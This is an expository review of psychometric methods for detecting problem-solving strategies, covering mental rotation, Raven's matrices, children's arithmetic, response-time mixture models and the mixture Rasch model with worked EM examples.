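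In *The Solution Strategy as an Indicator of the Developmental Stage*, Quaiser-Pohl, Rohe and Amberger (2010) asked 111 preschoolers to think aloud during the Picture Rotation Test, a mental rotation test for their age group, and identified seven strategies. They then applied latent class analysis to the answers of 565 preschoolers and reported that the classes confirmed these strategies.

The strategies were closely related to age. Quaiser-Pohl and colleagues propose that children begin by guessing or comparing details, then choose the picture closest in angle to the target, and finally use a holistic or analytic strategy. Choosing the closest angle should lead children to particular wrong answers, much as Rule I does on the balance scale.

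The spoken reports make the classes more credible because they are evidence from outside the test answers. But the comparison covered only two lists of strategies, which could match even if the model often put individual children in the wrong class. A stricter test would check whether children who describe a strategy also fall into the class named after it.

### Separating strategies by response time

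Response times can help distinguish strategies even when people make few mistakes. Mislevy, Wingersky and colleagues (1990), in *Resolving Mixtures of Strategies in Spatial Visualization Tasks*, used them to study tasks that people could solve either by rotation or by a nonspatial rule. Their model treats the test-takers as a mixture of two groups, one for each strategy. They used psychological theory to specify in advance how each group's response times should depend on the items, and the model to infer each person's group from their times.

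Suppose, for example, that four items have angles of 0°, 60°, 120° and 180°. Rotators are expected to take 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds, and people who use the rule are expected to take 2.5 seconds on each, so both groups have the same average. One person takes 1.4, 2.1, 2.8 and 3.6 seconds. If times follow a bell curve around the expected values with a standard deviation of half a second, this person's times are about 100 times as likely under rotation as under the rule. If the standard deviation is one second, they are only about three times as likely.

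Times varied so widely in Khazoum and colleagues' experiment that a researcher would probably need many more than four items per person. Mislevy and colleagues also assumed that each person used the same strategy on every item, though they discussed extending the model to people who switch. Someone who rotated the figures on half the items would fit neither group well.

### Changing the strategy by training

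Glück, Jirasko and Rollett (2002), in *Training-related changes in solution strategy in a spatial test*, tested people before and after training them in mental rotation. They analysed the answers with a mixed Rasch model, which groups people by their pattern of answers and allows ability to differ within each group. Before the training there were two groups, and the researchers concluded that one used a spatial strategy and the other compared patterns. After the training, almost everyone who had compared patterns had switched to the spatial strategy.

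This is stronger evidence than the classes alone. Researchers who fit classes to a single set of answers use those answers both to form the classes and to name them, and they can find a plausible name for almost any pattern. Training tests the interpretation, because if the people in the pattern-comparison class were avoiding rotation, teaching them to rotate should change which items they find hard, not just raise their scores.

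In a Rasch model, a general improvement would make every item easier by the same amount. Glück and colleagues used a second model that measures improvement separately for each type of item. People improved most on the items that required spatial thinking, as expected if the training had led them to rotate more.

Quaiser-Pohl and colleagues also looked at training, using latent transition analysis, which estimates how people move between classes from one test to the next. They concluded that training can affect mental rotation even in preschoolers.

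Neither result rules out the possibility that people became more skilled without changing strategy. Glück and colleagues inferred people's strategies from their answers both before and after the training. Someone who had always tried to rotate, but did it badly, might improve enough to move from the pattern-comparison class to the spatial class. Response times could help distinguish the two cases. Someone who has just started to rotate should begin to take longer at larger angles, while someone who was already rotating should have done so before the training.

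## Do people construct the answer to a matrix problem or eliminate the options?

Psychologists often measure reasoning ability with matrix problems, and one of the most widely used tests is Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. Each of the 36 items in its main set shows a three-by-three grid with a figure in every cell except the bottom right. The figures follow one or more rules, and the test-taker must choose the missing figure from eight options.

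Becker, Schmitz and colleagues (2016) describe an item of this type in *Preventing Response Elimination Strategies Improves the Convergent Validity of Figural Matrices*. In each row, the third cell contains all the squares from the first two cells, plus the circle segments that are in the first cell but not the second. The missing figure is a semicircle with two squares. In one version, the options show the semicircle opening in each of four directions, with and without the squares.

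One way to solve this is constructive matching. The test-taker works out both rules, applies them to the bottom row, pictures the missing figure, and then looks for it among the options.

The other way, response elimination, starts from the options. The test-taker notices that four of the eight options have no squares, looks back at the matrix, decides that the missing figure should have squares, and discards them. Comparing the direction of the semicircle in the same way may rule out three more. A person who never works out the rule for the semicircle still has a one in four chance of guessing correctly.

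Some people combine construction and elimination. They work out the rule for one feature, discard the options that break it, and move on to the next feature. The psychologist Andrew Jarosz and his colleagues call this strategy isolate-and-eliminate.

### Where people look

The distinction goes back to work by the educational psychologist Richard Snow in 1978 and 1980. Bethell-Fox, Lohman and Snow (1984), in *Adaptive reasoning*, recorded people's eye movements and confidence as they solved geometric analogies, in which one figure is to a second as a third is to one of four options. Von Gugelberg and Troche (2025), in *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures*, credit this early work with finding that people fall back on elimination when an item has more rules and figures than they can keep in mind. Niebaum and Munakata, in *Matrix Completion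 Strategies Across Development*, cite Snow for the view that constructive matching demands more of working memory, the ability to hold and process information over a few seconds.

In 2006, François Vigneau and colleagues applied eye tracking to Raven's test and proposed measures that should differ between the two strategies.

| Measure | Constructive matching | Response elimination |
|---|---|---|
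| Share of time spent looking at the matrix | Higher | Lower |
| Toggles (switches of gaze between matrix and options) per second | Fewer | More |
| Delay before the first look at the options | Longer | Shorter |

People who looked more like constructive matchers on these measures tended to score higher. But the average person in the study showed signs of both strategies. They spent 79 seconds on an item, 84% of it on the matrix, yet they first looked at the options after 17 seconds and switched between the matrix and the options 21 times.

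Some evidence suggests that the measures capture a lasting habit. The eye-tracking study *Working memory, strategy, and distraction on gF tasks* found that each person's strategy was highly consistent across Raven's matrices and a set of figural analogies. People who used elimination were more likely to be distracted by conspicuous wrong options, and the longer they looked at these, the less accurate they were.

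Eye movements are indirect evidence of strategy. A person who stares at the matrix may be working out a rule, memorising a figure to compare with the options, or thinking about something else.

### Combining eye movements with answers

Liu, Zhan and colleagues built a model that estimates ability and strategy together (*Using a multi-strategy eye-tracking psychometric model to measure intelligence*, 2023). They tested 202 students at a Chinese university on all 36 items without a time limit, and analysed data from 192. After studying each item, the students pressed a key and chose an option on a separate screen.

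The model treats the chance of a right answer as an average over the two strategies:

P(correct) = c × P(correct | construct) + (1 − c) × P(correct | eliminate)

Here c is the probability that this student used constructive matching on this item. A student who eliminates follows the ordinary Rasch model, with ability θ and item difficulty b. Constructive matching adds a gain e, which differs between items but is the same for every student:

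P(correct | construct) = exp(θ − b + e) / (1 + exp(θ − b + e))

The probability c depends only on the student's eye movements:

c = exp(s) / (1 + exp(s)), where s = ω₁ × M + ω₂ × G + ω₃ × L

M is the share of time spent on the matrix, G is the seconds per toggle, and L is the delay before the first look at the options, as a share of total time. Liu and colleagues standardised each measure within each item, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average student on that item. They used seconds per toggle instead of toggles per second so that high values of all three measures would indicate constructive matching.

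The estimated weights were 2.01 for time on the matrix, 0.08 for toggling and 1.32 for the delay. A student one standard deviation above average only in time on the matrix therefore has a c of 0.88. A student above average by the same amount only in seconds per toggle has a c of 0.52, hardly different from the 0.50 of a student who is average on all three measures. The 95% interval for the toggling weight ran from −0.77 to 0.94, and the model fitted slightly better without toggling.

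Suppose an item's difficulty equals the student's ability and its gain is 1. The student then has a 73% chance of success by constructing the answer and a 50% chance by eliminating options. If c is 0.88, the overall chance is 70%.

Because c can differ between items, the model allows students to switch strategy from one item to the next, whereas most mixture models assign each person to one strategy for the whole test. But the model can't detect a switch within an item, such as when a student tries to construct the answer, gives up and starts eliminating the options.

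Liu and colleagues compared the strategy model with a plain Rasch model using WAIC, an information criterion similar to AIC, for which lower values are better. The strategy model scored 6,396 and the Rasch model 6,485. For about 78% of the cases, the estimate of c was clearly above or below 0.5. The average c was 0.56 for the most able 30% of students and 0.45 for the least able 30%.

On 19 of the 36 items, the estimated gain from constructive matching did not differ significantly from zero. If the gain on an item really is zero, only the eye movements can provide information about strategy on that item.

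### Does the model measure strategy?

The better fit is weaker evidence for two strategies than it seems. The strategy model may fit better simply because it uses eye movements, which help predict who gets an item right and which the plain Rasch model leaves out. A fairer comparison would be with a model that adds the three eye measures directly to the Rasch formula, without any strategies. Liu and colleagues compared their model only with the plain Rasch model and with variants of their own model that used different eye measures.

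The meaning of c is also uncertain, because the data did not include anyone's actual strategy. The only outcome in the model is whether the answer was right, so the weights reflect how well each eye measure predicts success. The model also requires e to be zero or more, so constructive matching can never lower a student's chances. Together, these choices mean that any eye movements that go with better performance will count as constructive matching. If motivated students look longer at the matrix and also get more items right, they will have a high c regardless of how they solve the items.

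Liu and colleagues came across a version of this problem when they separated toggles to the correct option from toggles to wrong ones. The new model predicted right answers better, but many of its strategy labels changed, and the ones they inspected matched the students' eye movements less well. For example, one student seemed to have constructed an answer from a wrong rule and then kept checking the wrong option that fitted it, but the new model classified this as elimination.

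Because e can't be negative, the model also can't show when constructing an answer works worse than eliminating options. This could happen on items where students often misread one rule and confidently construct the wrong figure. The estimated gain for any such items would be near zero, so some of them could be among the 19.

To check the strategy labels, Liu and colleagues randomly chose five students for each item and showed two trained raters diagrams of where these students had looked, along with the model's classifications. The raters endorsed 88% and 86% of the classifications, and both endorsed 81%. But the diagrams came from the same eye movements the model had used, and the raters had learned which eye movements were typical of each strategy. Their agreement therefore shows only that the model applies the usual interpretation of eye movements fairly faithfully. Testing whether that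 interpretation is right would have required separate evidence, such as what the students said while solving the items.

Taking strategy into account hardly changed the students' ability estimates. The new estimates correlated 0.986 with those from the plain Rasch model and 0.984 with the number of right answers. Liu and colleagues take the first correlation as a sign that both models measure the same ability. It also means that eye tracking adds little if the only goal is to rank students.

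### Switching as the items get harder

Raven's items get harder as the test goes on, so if people fall back on elimination when they are overloaded, they should use it more towards the end. *Intra-individual strategy shifts in Raven's matrices* (Gonthier and Roulin, 2020) found this pattern in two samples of 100 people, using questionnaires about strategy. Only people who had a high working memory capacity and enjoyed effortful thinking kept using constructive matching later in the test. Jarosz and colleagues (2019) found a similar decline in constructive matching by asking people to think aloud.

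In Gonthier and Roulin's study, changes in strategy predicted 78% of the differences in accuracy between items, but they may not have caused most of the errors. Hard items lower accuracy whatever strategy people use. If hard items also make people give up on constructing the answer, accuracy will fall as people construct less, even if the change in strategy causes few of the errors.

Liu and colleagues found no relation between an item's difficulty and the average probability of constructive matching, which seems to contradict this, but their model could hardly have detected one. They standardised the eye measures within each item, and the formula for s has no constant term, so a student with average eye movements has a c of exactly 0.5 on every item. The average over all students therefore has to stay close to 0.5, even if every student switched to elimination on the last ten items.

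They found that strong students used constructive matching more on harder items (a correlation of 0.49 between c and difficulty), while weak students tended to use it less (−0.30, not statistically significant). But the average was held near 50%, so a rise in one group forces a fall among other students. The same correlations could arise if everyone shifted towards elimination and strong students shifted least, which is close to what Gonthier and Roulin reported.

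Von Gugelberg and Troche avoided this problem by not standardising within items. They tracked the eye movements of 210 people, who had 30 minutes for the 36 items. The main analysis covers only the 164 who finished, which may favour fast workers. As in earlier research, people with higher reasoning ability had eye movements more typical of constructive matching on all three measures, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7.

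The three measures gave conflicting evidence about how people's strategies changed during the test. Toggles per second fell slightly and the share of time on the matrix rose slightly, which suggests more constructive matching. But the share of total time that passed before people first looked at the options kept falling, which suggests more elimination.

This may have a simple explanation. Von Gugelberg and Troche suggest that people may look at the options early to get an overview of the problem. Suppose someone always glances at the options after 10 seconds and then goes back to the matrix to work out the rules. The delay is 50% of the total time on an item that takes 20 seconds, but 25% on one that takes 40 seconds. The measure would indicate a shift towards elimination even though the person did the same thing both times. People did generally spend longer on the later items.

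The study's main question was whether changes in strategy explain the item-position effect, a statistical pattern in which people's results on later items differ in ways that general reasoning ability doesn't explain, perhaps because some people learn the test's rules as they go. People with a stronger item-position effect reduced their toggling more (a correlation of −0.39 with the change in toggle rate), as they might if knowing the rules made it easier to construct answers. But they also tended to look at the options earlier, which suggests the opposite, and the effect had no clear relation to time spent on the matrix. The estimate of how much each person's toggling changed was unreliable (0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Since Raven's items always come in order of difficulty, the study can't separate learning from a reaction to harder items. Presenting the items in random order would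 help.

### Taking the options away

Becker and colleagues tested more directly how much elimination matters by removing the options from one version of a matrix test. They randomly assigned 151 psychology students to one of three versions of the 38-item test, which had the same matrices but different response formats. In the construction version, there were no options to eliminate, and students built the missing figure by clicking on symbols from a set of 24. The other two versions were multiple choice. One had perceptual distractors, wrong options that vary the visual parts of the right answer, like the semicircles and squares described earlier. The other had conceptual distractors, which follow a wrong or incomplete version of the rules.

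| | Construction | Conceptual distractors | Perceptual distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of right answers | 44% | 54% | 58% |
| Correlation with working memory | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Correlation with an intelligence test | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Students did worse when they had to construct the answer, as expected if some of them normally rely on elimination. But multiple choice also lets students guess blindly. If everyone who couldn't construct an answer had guessed among eight options, the average would have risen from 44% to 51%. Guessing could therefore explain at least half of multiple choice's advantage.

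Guessing can't explain the results on some of the hardest items. Only 7% of students solved item 32, which combines four rules, when they had to build the answer. Guessing among the options would raise this to about 19%, but 40% solved it with conceptual distractors and 62% with perceptual ones. Although students may have made more slips when assembling a complicated figure, elimination probably accounts for much of the gap. In the construction version, the share of right answers fell as the number of rules rose (a correlation of −0.49). With perceptual distractors, the relation was weak and not significant (−0.15).

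Elimination therefore seems to make some items much easier and leave others almost unchanged. Right and wrong answers can reveal elimination only if its effect varies between items in this way. But the items' order of difficulty was still similar across the three versions, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87.

Becker and colleagues also argue that preventing elimination makes the test a better measure of intelligence, but the evidence for this is less clear. Only 96 of the students took the intelligence test, about 32 per version. Scores on the construction version correlated 0.61 with intelligence, which was not significantly higher than the 0.53 for the version with perceptual distractors. The version with conceptual distractors had the lowest correlation, 0.12, even though these distractors are supposed to make elimination harder by requiring some understanding of the rules to rule them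 out. If elimination were the main reason for the weaker correlations, that version should have had the second-highest one.

Test developers have nevertheless adopted the construction format. *Rethinking rule diversity in figural matrices* (Weber, Jelen and colleagues, 2026) describes several such tests and explains that the record of clicks shows how people assemble their answers. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that people construct answers in different ways. Some completed the part of the figure that followed one rule before starting on the next, while others jumped between unfinished parts. People who jumped less tended to score higher (a correlation of −0.54 between jumps and scores).

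## Does one person keep to one strategy?

Young children often change strategy from one addition problem to the next. For about 15 years, most psychologists thought otherwise, because a simpler account fitted their data well. This was the min model, which Guy Groen and John Parkman put forward in 1972. It assumes that first and second graders solve every addition problem by counting up from the larger number. The number of counts equals the smaller (minimum) number, so the model predicts that

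time = a + b × smaller number

where a is the time a child needs to take in the problem and say the answer, and b is the time for one count. 3 + 6 and 7 + 3 should take equally long, and 5 + 4 should take one count longer.

*Some Counting Models for First-Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts* reports such times from children who answered the same problems on three days, in a different order each day, and saw the right answer after each problem. The analysis focused on the third day, when the children knew the procedure and were trying to answer quickly.

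Siegler concluded that the min model was wrong, although its prediction had held for groups and individual children, in Europe and North America, and in standard and special education.

### How an average hid five strategies

In *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987), Siegler timed children's answers to addition problems and asked how they had solved each one. When he averaged the times over all trials, they rose linearly with the smaller number, as in earlier studies. But the children reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. They described five strategies in all, and most reported using at least three.

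Siegler then sorted the trials by the strategy the child had reported. When children said they had counted up, the min model explained 86% of the variance in solution times, more than it had for all trials together. For every other reported strategy, it explained less than 40%, and other predictors did better. If the children had invented their reports, the model should have fitted about equally well whatever strategy they reported.

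The average was misleading because the smaller number affects which strategy children use as well as how long they count. Children retrieve answers from memory most often when both numbers are small. Suppose a child never counts up from the larger number, but either retrieves the answer in 2 seconds or counts from one in 8 seconds. She retrieves on 90% of trials when the smaller number is 1, and this share falls by ten percentage points with each step, to 50% when the smaller number is 5. Her average times are then 2.6, 3.2, 3.8, 4.4 and 5.0 seconds. These lie on a straight line, so an analyst would conclude that she counts up from the larger number at 0.6 seconds per count.

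Children's reports aren't always right. In a later experiment, some children told Siegler that they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number. *Fast and slow strategies in multiplication* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2018) also warns that asking for reports may interfere with how children solve problems and which strategies they choose. But errors in the reports would tend to reduce the difference between 86% and 40%, so they are unlikely to explain it.

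### How a child might choose a strategy

Siegler and his colleagues built a computer simulation to explain how children choose strategies. The simulation links each problem to possible answers, right or wrong, and stores a strength for each link. For example, 5 + 3 is linked to 8, but also to 6, 7 and 9. Each strategy also has a strength, which depends on how fast and accurate it has been on that problem and in general. New strategies get a temporary bonus, since the simulation would otherwise rarely use them.

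The simulation answers a problem as follows:

1. It picks a strategy at random, with a probability equal to that strategy's share of the total strength.
2. If it has picked a counting strategy, it counts and gives the result.
3. If it has picked retrieval, it draws one of the stored answers, again with a probability proportional to strength.
4. If the strength of that answer exceeds a threshold, called the confidence criterion, it gives the answer. Otherwise it goes back to step 1.
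5. It strengthens the link between the problem and the answer it gave, and updates the record of the strategy it used.

Suppose retrieval has a strength of 5, counting up 3 and counting from one 2, and the confidence criterion is 0.5. In Siegler's example, the answer 3 has a strength of 0.8 out of a total of 1 for the problem 2 + 1. The simulation then answers by retrieval 44% of the time, by counting up 33% and by counting from one 22%. On a problem whose strongest answer has a strength of only 0.3, no retrieved answer can pass the criterion, so the simulation counts up 60% of the time and counts from one 40%. The mix changes between problems even though each strategy keeps the same strength. The simulation can also use different strategies on the same problem, because the choice is partly random.

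Each correct count strengthens the right answer, until the simulation can retrieve it without counting. In a version for multiplication, the simulation got 8 × 9 wrong on eight of its first ten attempts. But 72 came up more often than any other single answer, and by the end of the learning phase the simulation was right 99% of the time.

Siegler reports that the simulation's errors, times and strategy choices are much like children's. This shows that children could choose sensibly without consciously weighing their options, though other mechanisms might produce the same patterns.

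His simulation couldn't discover new strategies, so he and Eric Jenkins studied how children do. They gave seven problems a day, for about 30 sessions, to nine four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing how to count up. Seven of the children discovered the strategy, some in the first five sessions and others only after the 25th. A later simulation, *SCADS*, discovers new strategies in the same order as children.

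Siegler came to describe development as a series of overlapping waves, in which a child has several strategies at every age and each becomes more common, then less common as the child uses others more. In a stage account, by contrast, a child counts up at one age and retrieves answers at a later one. Children don't necessarily use fewer strategies as they get older. In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun found that third graders and fifth graders each used nine strategies as a group on problems like 34 + 68. But individual fifth graders used more of them than individual third graders, who tended to concentrate on one or two.

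### Which strategy works better?

Because children choose their strategies, researchers can't simply compare how well each one works. A strategy may look fast only because children save it for easy problems, or because the children who use it are good at it. To remove this selection bias, Siegler and Patrick Lemaire proposed the choice/no-choice method in 1997. Participants first solve problems by choosing freely from a permitted set of strategies. Then, for each strategy in turn, researchers tell them to solve similar problems using only that strategy.

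Sixty-three Flemish sixth graders took a subtraction test of this kind. They could solve 614 − 596 by taking away the hundreds, tens and units of 596 in turn, or by adding up from 596 to 614. Their schools had taught them only to take away. The first three rows of the table give average times when the children had to use one strategy.

| | Adding up | Taking away |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference (such as 614 − 596) | 7.6 s | 16.7 s |
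| Large difference (such as 734 − 47) | 20.7 s | 20.6 s |
| Both types equally often | 14.2 s | 18.7 s |
| Types in the proportions the children chose | 11.7 s | 19.5 s |

When the children could choose, they added up on about 3.7 of the five small-difference problems but only 1.7 of the five large-difference ones. The last row shows what the average times would be with these proportions if the children's speed on each type of problem stayed the same. The apparent advantage of adding up grows from 4.5 seconds to 7.8, only because the children used it more on the problems that suited it. Children who saved more time by adding up also did it more often, with a correlation of 0.55.

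A drawback of the method is that the researcher has to explain the permitted strategies first. In earlier studies without this explanation, children hardly ever reported adding up, but these sixth graders did it on 60% of the problems when they could choose. This may be partly because they were older than most of the children in the earlier studies, but the explanation may also have encouraged them to add up.

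### What mixing does to latent classes

Most latent class models assign each person to one class for the whole test, so if someone mixes strategies, their class fits only some of their answers.

Suppose a test has ten items that are easy with strategy A and hard with strategy B, and ten that are easy with B and hard with A. One test-taker uses both strategies, A on a random 70% of the items and B on the other 30%.

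| | Success on items that suit A | Success on items that suit B | Expected score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses A | 90% | 30% | 12 |
| Always uses B | 30% | 90% | 12 |
| Uses A on 70% of items, B on 30% | 72% | 48% | 12 |

A typical mixer might correctly answer seven of the items that suit A and five of those that suit B. If the model has two equal-sized classes, one for A users and one for B users, this pattern is 441 times as likely in the A class. The model therefore gives the person a 99.8% probability of being an A user, although they used B on nearly a third of the items. The probability is so high because the model only compares A with B, so it doesn't show that the person used A throughout.

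With enough people like this, the analysis could find a third class, with success rates of 72% and 48%. The same pattern is about 11 times as likely in that class as in the A class. But as with random switching on the three-item rotation test, we can't tell from right and wrong answers whether these people mix A and B or use a single strategy with the same success rates. If everybody on the test mixed A and B in the same way, the analysis would need only one class.

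Class models don't strictly require each person to keep to one strategy. *Module 41 Differential Functioning IV Latent DIF* (2025), a teaching module on items that work differently for different groups, explains that mixture item response models treat a latent group as homogeneous because its members respond to items in similar ways. People who all mix strategies in the same proportions would meet that condition. If the proportions differ from person to person, a model with a few classes can only approximate those differences.

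### Sorting answers into fast and slow

The eye-tracking model for Raven's matrices allows a person's strategy to change from one item to the next. Other models do the same using response times, which are much easier to collect than eye movements.

*Can fast and slow intelligence be differentiated?* (Partchev and De Boeck, 2012) used an item response tree, which breaks an answer into steps and uses item response models for each step. The first step is whether the answer is fast or slow, and the second is whether it is right, with one model for fast answers and another for slow ones. In the version that Hofman and colleagues later applied to multiplication, all three models are Rasch models.

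Each person therefore has three parameters: a tendency to answer fast, an ability when answering fast, and an ability when answering slowly. Each item has three corresponding values for its easiness. If people use different strategies for fast and slow answers, the items' order of difficulty should differ between the two.

The researcher has to decide in advance what counts as fast, usually by splitting the times at the median. The tree then treats every answer faster than the cut-off as coming from the same process.

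Partchev and De Boeck applied their tree to a matrix test and a test of verbal analogies. Fast and slow answers had different patterns of item difficulty on both tests and seemed to draw on different abilities.

Hofman and colleagues tested a more specific prediction. Children remember the products of equal numbers, such as 7 × 7, especially well, but these are no easier to calculate than other products. If fast answers come mostly from memory and slow ones from calculation, equal numbers should help only when a child answers fast. The researchers analysed 180,651 answers that 3,551 children gave to 64 problems on Math Garden, the Dutch practice website. They counted an answer as fast if it took less than about 6.2 seconds.

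As predicted, problems that multiply a number by itself were easier among fast answers. Their odds of being answered correctly were about four times as high as for other problems, after allowing for problem size and easy multiplication tables. Hofman and colleagues found no such advantage among slow answers. Problems with 2, 5 or 9 were easier among both fast and slow answers, although the researchers had expected this only for calculation. They suggest that children can work out some of these products quickly enough for the answers to count as fast.

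The case for two separate processes is weaker than this result suggests. The tree with different abilities and item difficulties for fast and slow answers correctly predicted 77.9% of the held-out answers. A version that kept the abilities and difficulties in the same order for both kinds of answer predicted 76.3%. Item easiness for fast answers correlated 0.97 with item easiness for slow answers, so children mostly found the same problems hard at either speed.

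Math Garden also has a question-mark button, which lets children skip a problem without losing points. The analysis counted skips as wrong answers. Skips made up 33% of fast responses and 11% of slow ones. Since 59% of fast responses were right, about four fifths of the fast "errors" were skips. A child's measured ability on fast responses therefore partly reflects how willing the child is to skip. Some of the advantage for equal numbers could also arise because children skip those problems less often.

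### Letting the model find the boundary

Molenaar and de Boeck (2018), in *Response Mixture Modeling*, object that a fixed cut-off discards information. Researchers also can't use AIC or BIC to choose between cut-offs, because each one produces a different dataset. Their model treats every answer as a possible member of either a slow or a fast class:

P(correct) = π × P(correct | slow) + (1 − π) × P(correct | fast)

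Here π is the probability that the answer belongs to the slow class. Each item has its own difficulty and discrimination in each class, but a person's ability is the same in both. The formula resembles the one Liu and colleagues used for Raven's matrices, except that it uses response times instead of eye movements.

The model first works out how long this person would normally take on this item, given the person's general speed and the time the item usually needs. It then calculates z, the number of standard deviations by which the logarithm of the actual time is above or below that expectation. The probability π depends on z:

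π = exp(k(z − z₀)) / (1 + exp(k(z − z₀)))

The boundary z₀ is the point where an answer is equally likely to belong to either class, and k determines how sharply the classes separate there. The model estimates both from the data.

Molenaar and de Boeck applied it to 2,000 students' answers to 20 items from a Dutch secondary-school arithmetic exam. The estimates were −0.70 for z₀ and 5.8 for k. An answer that took exactly the expected time had a 98% probability of being in the slow class, while one that was a standard deviation faster had a 15% probability. The slow class contained 79% of the answers, so a median split would have put the boundary in the wrong place.

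Fast answers were generally more likely to be right on easy items, and slow answers on hard ones. A student of average ability had a 97% chance of getting one easy item right when answering fast and a 79% chance when answering slowly. On a harder item, the chances were 4% when answering fast and 55% when answering slowly. Molenaar and de Boeck suggest that fast answers to easy items come from more or less automatic processes, and that people fall back on slower, more error-prone methods when these fail.

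"Fast" answers didn't necessarily come from retrieval. On the first item, a student of average speed typically took nearly two minutes, and the boundary between the classes was at about 94 seconds. Success rates as low as 4% also suggest that some students were rushing or giving up. Molenaar and de Boeck treat the two classes mainly as a statistical tool for checking whether items behave differently in fast and slow answers, and don't assume that each class is a strategy.

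When simulated data had no separate classes, the results usually showed signs of this. In 68 of 80 datasets, the model put almost all the answers in a single class, and in another 11 it couldn't use response times to separate the classes. Standard information criteria were unsuitable for deciding whether the second class was needed, so the researchers checked whether item difficulties and discriminations clearly differed between the classes.

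The model also assumes that everyone switches strategies, so it can't properly classify the answers of a student who uses one strategy throughout. And because it compares each response time with the student's own usual speed, it can't distinguish between a student who retrieves every answer and one who calculates every answer quickly.

Other models make different assumptions about response times. Molenaar and de Boeck's model uses them to help predict the class of an answer, but doesn't give each class its own distribution of times. Some models do, and *A Heteroscedastic Hidden Markov Mixture Model for Responses and Categorized Response Times* (2019) warns that assuming the wrong shape for these distributions can bias the results.

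Researchers also use this approach outside ability testing. In *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026) argue that people with something to gain, such as job applicants, probably fake some answers and give others honestly, because they also want to seem credible and stay true to themselves. Their mixture model allows each person's strategy to change from question to question, and uses response times to help tell the strategies apart.

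Response times can only separate strategies that differ in speed. A child who works out 6 × 7 by adding sevens may take as long as one who starts from 5 × 7 and adds 7, and in a model with one fast and one slow class, their answers would then fall in the same class. Hofman and colleagues found that items differed less in easiness among slow answers than among fast ones, which they suggest may be because the slow answers came from several strategies.

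## How does a mixture item response model find groups who solve items differently?

Latent class analysis leaves out differences in ability within a class, and in the Rasch model, items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. In 1990, Rost combined the two in the mixture Rasch model, the simplest mixture item response model, so that people who share a strategy can still differ in how well they carry it out. Glück and colleagues used this model to track people as they moved from comparing patterns to rotating figures.

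### The parts of the model

The model assumes that each person belongs to one of several latent classes. Within class g, the Rasch formula applies with that class's own item difficulties:

P(correct | g) = exp(θ − b_ig) / (1 + exp(θ − b_ig))

Here θ is the person's ability, which can differ between members of the same class, and b_ig is the difficulty of item i in class g. Each class contains a share π_g of the test-takers. For someone whose class is unknown, the chance of success is the average over the classes, weighted by their shares:

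P(correct) = Σ_g π_g × P(correct | g)

With only one class, the mixture Rasch model is the ordinary Rasch model. If everyone within each class has the same ability, it becomes an ordinary latent class model.

### Taking ability out of the calculation

Nobody knows the test-takers' abilities, and Rost didn't want to assume a distribution for them. He used the property of the Rasch model that applied in the three-item rotation test: among people in one class with the same number of right answers, ability has no effect on which items they got right. The probability of a response pattern x with r right answers therefore splits into two factors:

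P(x | g) = P(x | r, g) × P(r | g)

The second factor is the share of class g that scores r. Rost estimates it directly for each score, so the abilities in a class can have any distribution. The first factor depends only on the item difficulties:

P(x | r, g) = exp(−Σ_i x_i b_ig) / Φ_rg

Here x_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the sum covers the difficulties of the items the person got right. Φ_rg is the total of the numerators for all patterns with r right answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities of those patterns add up to 1.

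Suppose three items have difficulties −1, 0 and 1 in class A and 1, 0 and −1 in class B, and a person gets only the first item right. In class A, the three patterns with one right answer have probabilities proportional to exp(1) = 2.718, exp(0) = 1 and exp(−1) = 0.368, which add up to 4.086. Among people in class A with one right answer, the probability of this person's pattern is therefore 2.718 / 4.086, or 0.665. In class B it is 0.368 / 4.086, or 0.090. If the classes are equally large and have the same distribution of scores, the probability that the person belongs to class A is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.090), or 0.88.

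| Only right answer | Probability in class A | Probability in class B | Probability of belonging to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.88 |
| Item 2 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.50 |
| Item 3 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.12 |

Classification quickly becomes more certain as items are added. On a nine-item test with three items of each kind, someone whose only correct answers were on the three items that are easy for class A would have a 99.8% probability of belonging to A.

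The number of right answers can also help show which class a person belongs to. If 40% of class A but only 20% of class B get exactly one of the three items right, the probability of being in class A rises from 0.88 to 0.94 for the person with only item 1 right. It rises from 0.50 to 0.67 for the person with only item 2 right, whose pattern is equally likely in both classes among people with one right answer.

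### Estimating the classes

The full likelihood multiplies the probabilities of everybody's patterns. If n(x) people gave pattern x, its logarithm is

ln L = Σ_x n(x) × ln[Σ_g π_g × P(r | g) × P(x | r, g)]

If researchers knew who belonged to which class, they could simply fit a Rasch model to each class. If they knew the difficulties and class sizes, they could work out each person's probable class, as in the example. They know neither, so Rost used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between the two tasks:

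1. Choose starting values for the class sizes, item difficulties and score distributions. They can be random.
2. In the E step, calculate the probability of each class for every response pattern, and divide the people who gave that pattern among the classes in proportion.
3. In the M step, treat these fractional counts as data. A class's new size is its count divided by the total, and its new score distribution is the share of its count at each score. Its new difficulties are the ones that make its counts most probable.
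4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood barely changes.

Suppose 400 people each get exactly one of the three items right, with 200 getting the first, 100 the second and 100 the third. Starting from equal class sizes and the difficulties above, the E step assigns 176.2 of the first group to class A, along with 50 of the second and 11.9 of the third. Class A now has 238.1 people, so its share rises from 50% to 60%. Item 1 accounts for 74% of class A's right answers, more than the 66.5% that the starting difficulties imply. The M step therefore makes item 1 easier for class A, whose difficulties become −1.32, −0.06 and 1.38. Class B's become 0.68, −0.06 and −0.62, and the next E step uses these values.

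Three items are enough to show a single round but too few to fit the model. With two classes, the model would have nine parameters, while the eight possible response patterns give only seven independent frequencies.

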